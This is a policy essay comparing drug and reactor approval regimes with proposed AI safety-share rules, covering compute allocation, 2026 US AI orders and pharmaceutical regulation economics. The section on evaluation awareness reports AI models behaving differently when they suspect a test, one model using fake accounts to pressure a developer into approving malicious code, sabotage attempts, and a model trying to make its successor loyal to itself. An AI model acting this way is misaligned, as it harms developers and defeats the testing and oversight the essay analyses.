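# Limits of the Drug and Nuclear Analogies for Compulsory AI Safety Effort

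## What are an approval gate and a safety share?

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product and may not proceed until a regulator has reviewed the results and given approval. The point at which the firm must wait for that decision is called a gate. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs gates for new medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs them for power reactors.

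A safety share is a rule that would require companies developing artificial intelligence to devote a minimum fraction of their research budget, staff effort or compute to safety research. The idea is much newer than the approval gate and so far exists only in proposals. Compute is the processing capacity, usually counted in chip-hours, that a developer uses to train, study and run its models. Safety research is work that makes models less likely to cause harm, whether or not it also makes them more capable. Capability research is work that makes them more capable, including experiments, data generation and training.

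People debating AI rules often cite drug and nuclear regulation. Some treat it as proof that government oversight of dangerous technology works, while others use the phrase "an FDA for AI" as a warning.

### How a drug gets approved

Drug development starts with laboratory and animal work, which answers basic questions about safety, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. A company can begin this work without the agency's agreement. The FDA reports that most drugs that companies test in animals never reach human testing.

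The first gate comes before any trial in people, when the company must file an Investigational New Drug application. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application includes toxicity results from animals, manufacturing details, the plan for each proposed study and any data from earlier human use. A team that includes a medical officer, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The team can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it, for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and more often the reviewers send comments and the trial goes ahead.

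Trials then run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months to find out how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It provides more safety data and helps researchers design the larger trials. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people and lasts one to four years. In this phase, the company must show that the drug benefits patients, and rarer side effects emerge. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 percent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent from phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. The company does not need new approval to move from one phase to the next, but it must tell the reviewers about new protocols and serious side effects, and they can halt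 a trial under way.

The second gate comes before a drug goes on the market. According to the same guide, a company needs adequate data from two large, controlled trials before it files a marketing application. Reviewers examine everything the company has submitted and decide whether to approve the drug. The company may not market it until they do. After approval, the agency continues to monitor safety, and further studies can involve several thousand volunteers.

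### How a reactor gets its licence

The first gate in reactor licensing comes earlier, before the reactor is built. The NRC licenses reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and almost every American power reactor now running went through the two-step procedure in Part 50 of the agency's regulations.

A company may choose a site, draw up a design and clear the land without a licence. It then applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary safety analysis that explains how the plant would behave in normal operation and in accidents. NRC staff review the design, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, gives its opinion, and the agency holds a hearing. The company may not build the structures that matter for safety until it has the permit, though the NRC can allow some foundation work earlier.

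The construction permit lets the company build the plant but not run it. During construction, the company completes the design and files a final safety analysis with its application for an operating licence. NRC inspectors check the work on site. The company may not load nuclear fuel until the NRC grants the licence, so a finished plant can stand idle.

In 1989 the NRC added a second route, Part 52, partly to remove that risk. A reactor vendor can have a standard design certified once, for use at many sites, and a utility can apply for a combined licence that covers construction and operation together. The second check is narrower on this route. Before the utility loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant as built meets acceptance criteria written into the licence. On either route the agency keeps inspectors at the plant for as long as it runs and can order it to shut down.

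### What a safety share would require

An AI developer has to divide its chips among several uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice with three uses: capability research, safety research and inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' questions, write code and do other paid work. In the model's reference case, Gan assumes that 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to inference. The chips are largely interchangeable. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its own as "a single, fungible pool". Extra safety research therefore takes compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays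 them.

Anyone drafting a safety share has to settle what to count, what fraction to demand and what to take the fraction of.

Money is the easiest to count because companies already keep accounts. Staff effort captures work that needs thought more than hardware, and compute captures the large experiments that only a frontier developer can run. (The frontier is the most capable models in existence, including unreleased ones.) The three measures can differ widely for the same company. For example, a group of theorists costs a lot in salaries but uses very few chips.

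The drafter also has to decide which work counts as safety, and proposals already differ on this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would count any computing job that makes models even slightly more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Its example is an invented company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 19 percent on customers and 4 percent on research with minimal capability effects. Another 4 percent runs classifiers, which automatically check for misuse. Counting the classifiers as safety would double the company's safety share from 4 to 8 percent with no change in its work.

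The denominator matters just as much. In Gan's reference case, safety research takes 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. A rule requiring 25 percent of all compute would make the developer multiply its safety compute by five, while one requiring 25 percent of research compute would take less than three times as much, if total research compute stayed the same. The share also depends on when compute is counted. Gan assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a fixed fraction of current compute would double too, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent applied to the compute it had secured by then.

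### The main proposals

The best-known proposal for a safety share is one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least that fraction of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported when the first version appeared that the signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the definitive version in May 2024. The share is a fraction of research and development spending, so it does not take spending on customers into account.

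Their list of qualifying work covers making models honest and robust, understanding their inner workings, testing them for dangerous abilities and building defences against misuse. It also includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. A company could therefore reach one third while devoting much less than that to catastrophic risk. There was still a clear case for some increase, since only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety, according to estimates the paper cites.

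Bengio and colleagues propose both a safety share and something close to approval regulation in the same short paper. The one-third share is an appeal to companies and funders, while the regulatory proposals are addressed to governments. They cite pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy as fields in which society effectively uses government oversight to reduce risk. They ask governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Developers would bear the burden of proof and would have to present a structured, evidence-based argument that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

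A second proposal aims instead to pace the frontier, which means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of capability. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues set out four options after what they describe as most of a week's work. One option sets minimum shares of a company's compute for two uses, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish. The publication requirement helps with enforcement because auditors could check that the company had released its code and results, without having to judge whether a project is really about safety. It would also make it harder to hide capability work in the safety share.

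The two floors, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, add up to 95 percent. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research. A developer that started from Gan's reference case would have to cut capability research to a tenth of its former share. This safety share therefore also slows capability research, mostly through the floor for customers. With only the 25 percent floor for safety, the developer could take the extra chips for safety work from its customers and continue capability research at full speed.

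Lifland and colleagues place the option in a sequence of measures. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would bar companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, perhaps until nine months after training ended. They consider a ceiling on risk ideal if officials could run it well. Outside assessors would judge each company against a limit, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Like drug approval, a risk ceiling depends on evidence. They would adopt it last because it needs more preparation and because risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for government incompetence or bad faith.

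The most modest of the three proposals is *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong. It asks companies to commit 25 percent of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as models improve further. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into one number; the post gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. ptd takes the 25 percent from a range for the safety portion of nuclear plants' capital costs, and acknowledges that it is inadequate. The post cites an estimate that AI would outperform top human experts at about 210, only five points later. ptd favors the proposal because companies might agree to it, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

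### "Just like an FDA drug"

The White House took up the comparison with medicines in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which such models would be released to the public after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* both quote the remark.

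The order that followed was much weaker. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that President Trump postponed a first version on 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Yet the leaked draft was voluntary. It asked companies for 90 days of government access before launch and expressly imposed no licensing requirement. Görgen also objects to the comparison with the FDA, a civilian agency that makes rules after public comment and has to defend its decisions in court. The draft instead gave the testing to the National Security Agency, which would do it in secret.

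Trump signed the revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science council, wrote in a post that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. The conservative site NewsBusters quoted the post in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

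That reading goes somewhat beyond the order's text. Section 3(c) says that "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as their authority for a licence, but the clause does not remove powers they hold under other laws. It also does not bind Congress, where members have since drafted bills that would let a federal regulator block a model.

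Officials used one of those other powers within ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring non-US nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users a day later. The department lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted entities. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the White House maintained that the order's provisions were voluntary and that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release.

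Critics still described the result as de facto licensing, including the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. An AI developer in the autumn of 2026 could therefore have its release delayed without any public standard to meet, whereas a drug company knows which trials it must run and who will judge them. This makes the episode weak evidence about how a real approval gate for AI would perform.

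### Permission and inputs

None of these events involved a safety share. Hassett's remark and the dispute over the June order were about permission to release a model, while the one-third, 70/25 and 25 percent proposals are about how a developer uses its money and chips. A floor that rises with a capability score, as in ptd's post, is still a safety share, because the score measures how capable models are, not how safe they are.

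An approval gate withholds permission until the evidence is good enough, while a safety share requires a developer to devote a set fraction of its resources to safety regardless of the evidence. A drug company cannot sell a drug that fails in phase 3, however much it has spent on safety studies. Under a 25 percent safety share, a developer that has met the requirement may release a model that its own safety researchers distrust, and a rival whose models pass every test must still meet the full 25 percent.

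## What does an approval agency do that a spending share does not?

An approval agency gives a firm a reason to produce good evidence about its product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, attribute this to the agency's combined powers to require tests and to refuse permission if the results fall short. Governments sometimes use one power without the other. The European Union's AI Act requires a check against standards before a high-risk system goes into use, and a 2023 American executive order required developers to report certain test results without giving officials a veto. When one agency holds both powers, each strengthens the other. The agency can set detailed testing methods because its decision rests on the results, and firms follow those methods because they cannot sell their products otherwise.

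### Why a veto leads to more testing

A firm with no regulator stops testing once it is confident enough to sell. How confident it needs to be depends on its own profits and losses, and harm to other people counts mainly when it leads to lawsuits or lost customers. A regulator will probably require more confidence than the firm would, according to Carpenter and Ezell, so the firm has to keep testing after it would otherwise have stopped.

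Suppose a company believes there is an 80 percent chance that its new product is safe, and would be willing to sell at 70 percent. Without an approval agency, it sells at once. If an agency requires 95 percent, the product earns nothing until the company meets that standard. Suppose one more trial costs $50 million and has an even chance of satisfying the agency. If the product would earn $400 million once approved, the trial is worth $200 million on average, so the company runs it. If the product would earn only $80 million, the trial is worth $40 million, so the company gives up, even though the product was probably safe. The agency's veto therefore leads to more testing, but it can also stop good products. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the trials, and little from the agency's own decision.

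Under a safety share, the same company would have no such reason to run the trial. The result would not affect whether the company may sell, and the $50 million would count towards the quota like any other safety spending. The company was already willing to sell, so a further trial would mostly risk bad news. It would do better to choose safety projects that also improve the product.

A firm can choose its tests badly when nobody requires a particular one. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid treatment for strep throat sold in 1937. The manufacturer's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates. Nobody tested it for toxicity until patients had died. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety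 before selling a new drug. A rule about how much the manufacturer spent on testing would not have made it test for toxicity.

A drug company must also keep returning to the regulator for approvals. Patents make its newest products the most profitable, so even a rich company depends on approvals it has yet to win. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a good reputation with the regulator can improve the odds of the next approval and shorten the wait, which gives the company a reason to behave well now. AI developers release models much more often than drug companies launch drugs, so under an approval agency they would have even more future decisions at stake. An auditor checking a safety share can't offer a similar incentive, because a company that reaches 25 percent has done all the rule requires.

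Companies' behavior after approval suggests how much the veto matters. The FDA often wants further studies once a drug is on sale, when the company already has permission to sell it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies, or 31 percent. Some of the studies may have needed more time, so the low figure can't be attributed entirely to the lack of a veto. It is still a bad sign for a safety share, which would also require companies to do research without making any permission depend on it.

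### Knowledge as a product of approval

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's approval requirement is valuable as much for the information it produces as for the dangerous products it stops. The institute draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies now give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency turns into information for the public. The FDA also keeps databases of clinical trials and harmful side effects.

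That account probably gives the agency too much credit. Carpenter and Ezell describe regulation and science advancing together. Under the 1906 drug law, the federal government could remove a medicine from sale but could not block it beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Both relied on progress in pharmacology, statistics and trial design.

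According to AI Now, companies cooperate with the FDA mainly because it controls entry to the market, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a routine annual expense. A safety share enforced only by fines would face the same problem, because a developer might decide that the compute was worth more than the fine.

A spending share could still produce knowledge, especially if companies had to publish the code and results of their safety work, as Lifland and colleagues propose. Published research might help every developer, while much of a drug company's file concerns a single product. But the developer would choose what to study, and an official deciding whether to allow a release needs answers about that particular model and its dangers. AI Now would add a question about benefits, because the FDA weighs a drug's effectiveness together with its risks, while AI policy has concentrated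 on harm. Required safety spending would produce evidence of benefits only incidentally.

### The conditions that approval needs

Drug approval works partly because of features of the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that make it possible and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They stress that frontier AI could later meet conditions it does not meet now. For each condition, the table adds whether a safety share would also need it.

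| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? | Does a safety share need it? |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | Partly. Models have names and release dates, but later changes can alter their risks. | No. It applies to a company's total resources. |
| Identifiable firms | Mostly, for the original developers. Less so for firms that adapt their models. | Yes. |
| Tests that measure risk | Not for the worst harms. | No, but it needs a definition of safety research. |
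| Observable testing | Partly. Developers run many tests that no regulator sees. | No, but auditors must see where money or compute goes. |
| Observable development | Partly. Large training runs are hard to hide, small modifications are not. | Yes, in part. Hidden compute would make the reported share wrong. |
| A manageable industry | Yes, while only a few companies can afford the frontier. | It helps, because auditors have fewer companies to check. |

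The product is harder to define in AI than in medicine. A molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. A model's behaviour can change after further training or when someone connects it to new software, so regulators would have to decide which changes require a new approval.

Unreleased products raise another difficulty. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will take it for another use, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy and run. Requiring approval only before release would come too late to prevent this, so they ask whether developers should also need approval for large training runs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the legal case for requiring approval before a developer trains a model, publishes the model itself,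 or provides access to it through the developer's servers.

Firms are easier to identify, at least at the frontier. Training costs limit the number of competitors, and Carpenter and Ezell note that OpenAI and Anthropic had already assigned people to document how they assess catastrophic risks. But regulators know much less about AI companies than about banks. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and regulators follow hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter. A company that builds on someone else's model can be even harder to supervise, because it may change the model's risks without having the expertise or information to test them.

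A safety share avoids several of these problems. An official could apply it to a company's whole budget without defining a model or measuring its risk. The government would still have to check what counted as safety work, but it could start before anyone knew how to test the models properly. This is a practical advantage because frontier AI is further from meeting the testing condition than any of the others.

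### When the model suspects a test

Medical researchers usually know where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, for which medicine has established measurements and decades of experience. A subfield also studies the harm that cancer drugs do to the heart. Trials also include enough people to put a limit on how common a harm is likely to be. A common rule of thumb is that if none of *n* patients suffers a given harm, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. A phase 3 trial in which none of 3,000 people suffers the harm therefore suggests a rate below one in 1,000. This inference assumes that researchers would recognise the harm and that later patients will respond like those in the trial.

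AI testers can collect much larger samples because they don't need to recruit patients. By the same rule, 30,000 independent runs of a model without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 10,000. But neither assumption is safe here. Some harms from AI have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, with the stress tests that regulators apply to financial institutions. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

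The other assumption fails if evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, changes its behavior. Suppose the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 96 percent of the 30,000 runs, leaving 1,200 that did not mention one. No failures in those 1,200 would support a failure rate below one in 400, a bound 25 times weaker than the original. Even this may be optimistic, because a model can register that it is in a test without writing so.

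A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In its own audits, Anthropic tries to measure whether the model acts on it by looking inside the model for signs of awareness that shape a choice. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the audits found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct the test results for the awareness without that information.

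The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. During one of its security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the tests explains the improvement. An approval agency would have to settle that question before it could treat the newer models' results as grounds for approval.

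Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. An agency could therefore refuse a model with some confidence after bad results, but good results would give it much weaker grounds for approval. In an earlier set of tests, for example, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued an attempt at sabotage 7 percent of the time and that Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute urged caution in interpreting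 the results, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour.

Testers have some ways to respond. UK AISI has built a tool that makes tests look more like ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings. With that access, they could detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, and alter its internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes. Monitoring after release may also become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

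### Paying for effort

Under a safety share, a developer that found a serious fault would not have to do any more safety work than one that found nothing, and it would have no legal duty to fix the fault. Lifland and colleagues use the example of a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one instead of to people. Slowing down might help, but they would want the company to withdraw the model until it had good protections. Under a safety share, the company could keep the model running and still meet its requirement.

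They also object that a fixed limit on the compute for capability research gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. That time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and more capable models could help with safety research.

Yet a spending share can pay for research that a veto on individual products tends to neglect. A firm seeking approval wants evidence about the model it hopes to release next, and has less reason to fund research that may take years or help its competitors. One of Salvador's most urgent recommendations is to improve the tests, and a safety share could fund that work before any approval agency opened. But a developer free to pick its own projects would have little reason to build a test that might block its models, so the rule would probably have to reserve part of the money for testing methods or give it to outside researchers.

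### Rules that reward evidence

Salvador's own proposal keeps the veto and makes the evidence more flexible. It is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a set amount of compute. To apply, it would submit a timeline, an estimate of the model's capabilities and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that particular model, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that it met each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and if the regulator accepted the results, it would issue a deployment card stating how the developer could use the model and what precautions it had to maintain.

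Tailored requirements suit a technology whose dangers change from one model to the next. Testing remains difficult, though, because someone has to think of every important danger and find an experiment that can reveal it. Salvador lists both tasks among the scheme's five main challenges. The other three are unauthorised use (including inside the company), the possibility that a compute threshold is a poor guide to which models are safe, and the burden on American innovation.

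The risk ceiling proposed by Lifland and colleagues would reward evidence more broadly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the limit by slowing down, using a less efficient but safer algorithm, paying for closer monitoring, or giving a named manager the power to withdraw a model. With a strong safety case, it could advance faster. None of these choices would change what it owed under a safety share.

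Lifland and colleagues' example of a ceiling, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, is far higher than ordinary safety regulation allows. They contrast it with the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour. They call their own figure enormously high and still think that companies might struggle to meet it. They suppose that assessors put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent without letting China take the lead. Three companies each running a 1 percent monthly risk for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 percent.

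Because the estimates are subjective, companies would press assessors for lower ones, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Lifland and colleagues think compute shares are safer in this respect, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company and officials would find it harder to disguise favouritism. They also doubt that a limit on near-term risk would do enough for long-term safety research, which is where a share is strongest.

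The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggested a more conditional rule in 2026. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies would carry on as before below the threshold, but above it the government would encourage them to move chips and staff from the risky work to serving customers, building new applications, or researching safety and society's defences. The rule would therefore change little for companies if the feared acceleration never came, whereas an ordinary safety share applies from the first day.

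How well this rewards evidence depends on what the threshold measures, which the institute leaves for later analysis. A company that finds a safer way to automate its research still has to move its resources if officials define the threshold by the speed of research or by a model's capabilities. It can continue if they define the threshold by risk, but officials will then need a measure of risk they can trust.

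## Through what channels did drug approval slow new drugs?

Economists have measured the drawbacks of requiring evidence before sale most closely for American medicines, and much of their work concerns the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings in 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value, but Congress acted only after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, although some American doctors had received it for experiments.

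Before 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had a limited time to object. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over trials in people. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

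Approval can slow new products through four channels. Companies wait longer before they can sell, they pay for trials, they risk refusal, and they face fixed costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones. Early studies mostly measured the combined effect. Later research separates some of the channels, which matters here because a safety share would not reproduce all of them.

### Did the 1962 law cause the fall?

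The decline began before the law. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 and only 27 in the low year just before the amendments passed. To find out what would have happened next without them, Peltzman used a simple model:

n = k(N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N is the number companies have already developed, and N* is the number they would like to have available. N* depends on recent prescription sales and spending on doctors' services. Companies close a fraction k of the gap between N and N* each year, and Peltzman estimated k at about two-thirds from data for 1948 to 1962. The model reproduced the slump before the amendments. For the years after 1962, it predicted a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

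That attribution is the weakest step, because the model rests on 15 yearly observations and treats anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Scientists might have already made the easier discoveries. Even without the law, thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious, and advances in toxicology might have made testing more expensive.

In 1978, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, used Britain as a control to try to remove these other causes. British companies drew on the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British families directly. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The paper compared research productivity, meaning the number of new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar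 of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If everything except the American law affected both countries equally, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug.

The fuller statistical analysis put the increase at 1.8 to 2.3 times, more than a third of the total rise in cost per drug. Britain is an imperfect control, partly because the British data covered only two years before 1962. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law raised their costs too. The comparison treats that increase as part of a worldwide trend and so probably understates the law's effect. British productivity fell further, by more than half, in the early 1970s, as Britain's own stricter law took effect.

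In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt gave another answer, arguing that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable, so the fall in the total meant little. Peltzman had already looked at expert ratings from hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association. According to Grabowski and colleagues, these suggest that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Sales figures also count against Schmidt's argument. If companies had held back only their worst drugs, the remaining ones should have sold better on average, but the average new drug's market share was slightly smaller in 1967–71 than in 1957–61.

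Peltzman also tested whether exaggerated claims had misled doctors. If they had, demand for drugs launched before 1962 should have fallen relative to demand for drugs launched under the stricter law, as doctors gained experience with the older drugs. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more by missing useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. But the test assumes that doctors can learn from experience whether a drug works, which is difficult when patients often recover without treatment. It also leaves out any gain in safety. The evidence that the law kept out useful drugs is therefore stronger than the estimate of the net loss.

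### Waiting to sell

*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) separates the money that companies spend on a drug from the cost of waiting. It uses figures from ten companies for 106 drugs and spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. On average, companies spent $1.395 billion per approved drug, in 2013 dollars. The paper then adds the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At its rate of 10.5 percent a year above inflation, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This adds $1.163 billion, according to CenterWatch's *$2.5B to develop a new drug and win marketing approval*, for a total of $2.558 billion, about 45 percent of which is the cost of waiting.

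These figures come from confidential company data, and the Tufts University centre that produced them accepts grants from drug companies. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, describes all three authors as industry consultants. The waiting cost also depends heavily on the chosen rate of return. Much of the wait has little to do with the FDA, since any careful company would spend years in the laboratory and test its drug on patients before selling it.

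The FDA's review is a smaller part of the wait. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that review time grew from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002, and attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws. By DiMasi and colleagues' method, ten extra months at the end of development would add about 9 percent, or roughly $220 million, to the cost of developing a drug.

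Faster review could also let more dangerous drugs through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) developed a method for weighing speed against safety in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* and applied it to the fee laws. Philipson and Sun put the total benefit of faster review at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost of reduced safety at most at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the harm, which is good evidence that the old queue was too long. But this evidence mainly concerns earlier access to drugs that companies had already developed, and does not show how many more drugs they went on to invent.

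Trials usually take much longer than the agency's review, and their length affects what companies choose to study. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, examined this in cancer research. A company usually has to show that a cancer drug prolongs life, so it must follow patients until enough of them have died. One company-funded trial in advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while a trial in early-stage prostate cancer funded by the government's National Cancer Institute took 18. The same pattern appears across almost four decades of trials. Nearly 12,000 were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body and about 6,000 to patients with localised cancer, but only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

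Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers receive less research because they offer scientists fewer promising leads. They looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. In leukaemia, for example, researchers can use blood counts, so a trial in patients who live longer need not take longer. Research on these cancers did not decline as survival times rose. They also found that long waits discouraged private funders more than public ones. They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. According to the Institute for Progress, their results imply that each year cut from the wait raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

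Budish and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect but can't say which matters more. A patent usually starts when a company invents a drug, so a long trial uses up years of protection from competitors. Managers may also give too much weight to quick profits. In either case, an agency can shorten the wait by changing the evidence it accepts. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compared the studies behind 107 cancer drugs. Measuring how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, instead of how long they lived overall, saved 11 months, and measuring whether tumours responded to treatment saved 19 months.

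A safety share does not make models wait for approval, so even a ten-year safety project would not delay the release of a finished model. But the cancer results suggest a weakness in a safety share. A company that prefers quick results would probably fill its quota with short projects, so a share might do little for long-term safety research unless the rule reserved money for it.

### Losing the investment

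The FDA rarely formally refuses a drug. DiMasi and colleagues followed 1,442 compounds that companies first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. By the end of 2013, the FDA had approved 103 of them. The companies had abandoned 1,146 during trials and only 11 after applying for approval, and the rest were still in progress.

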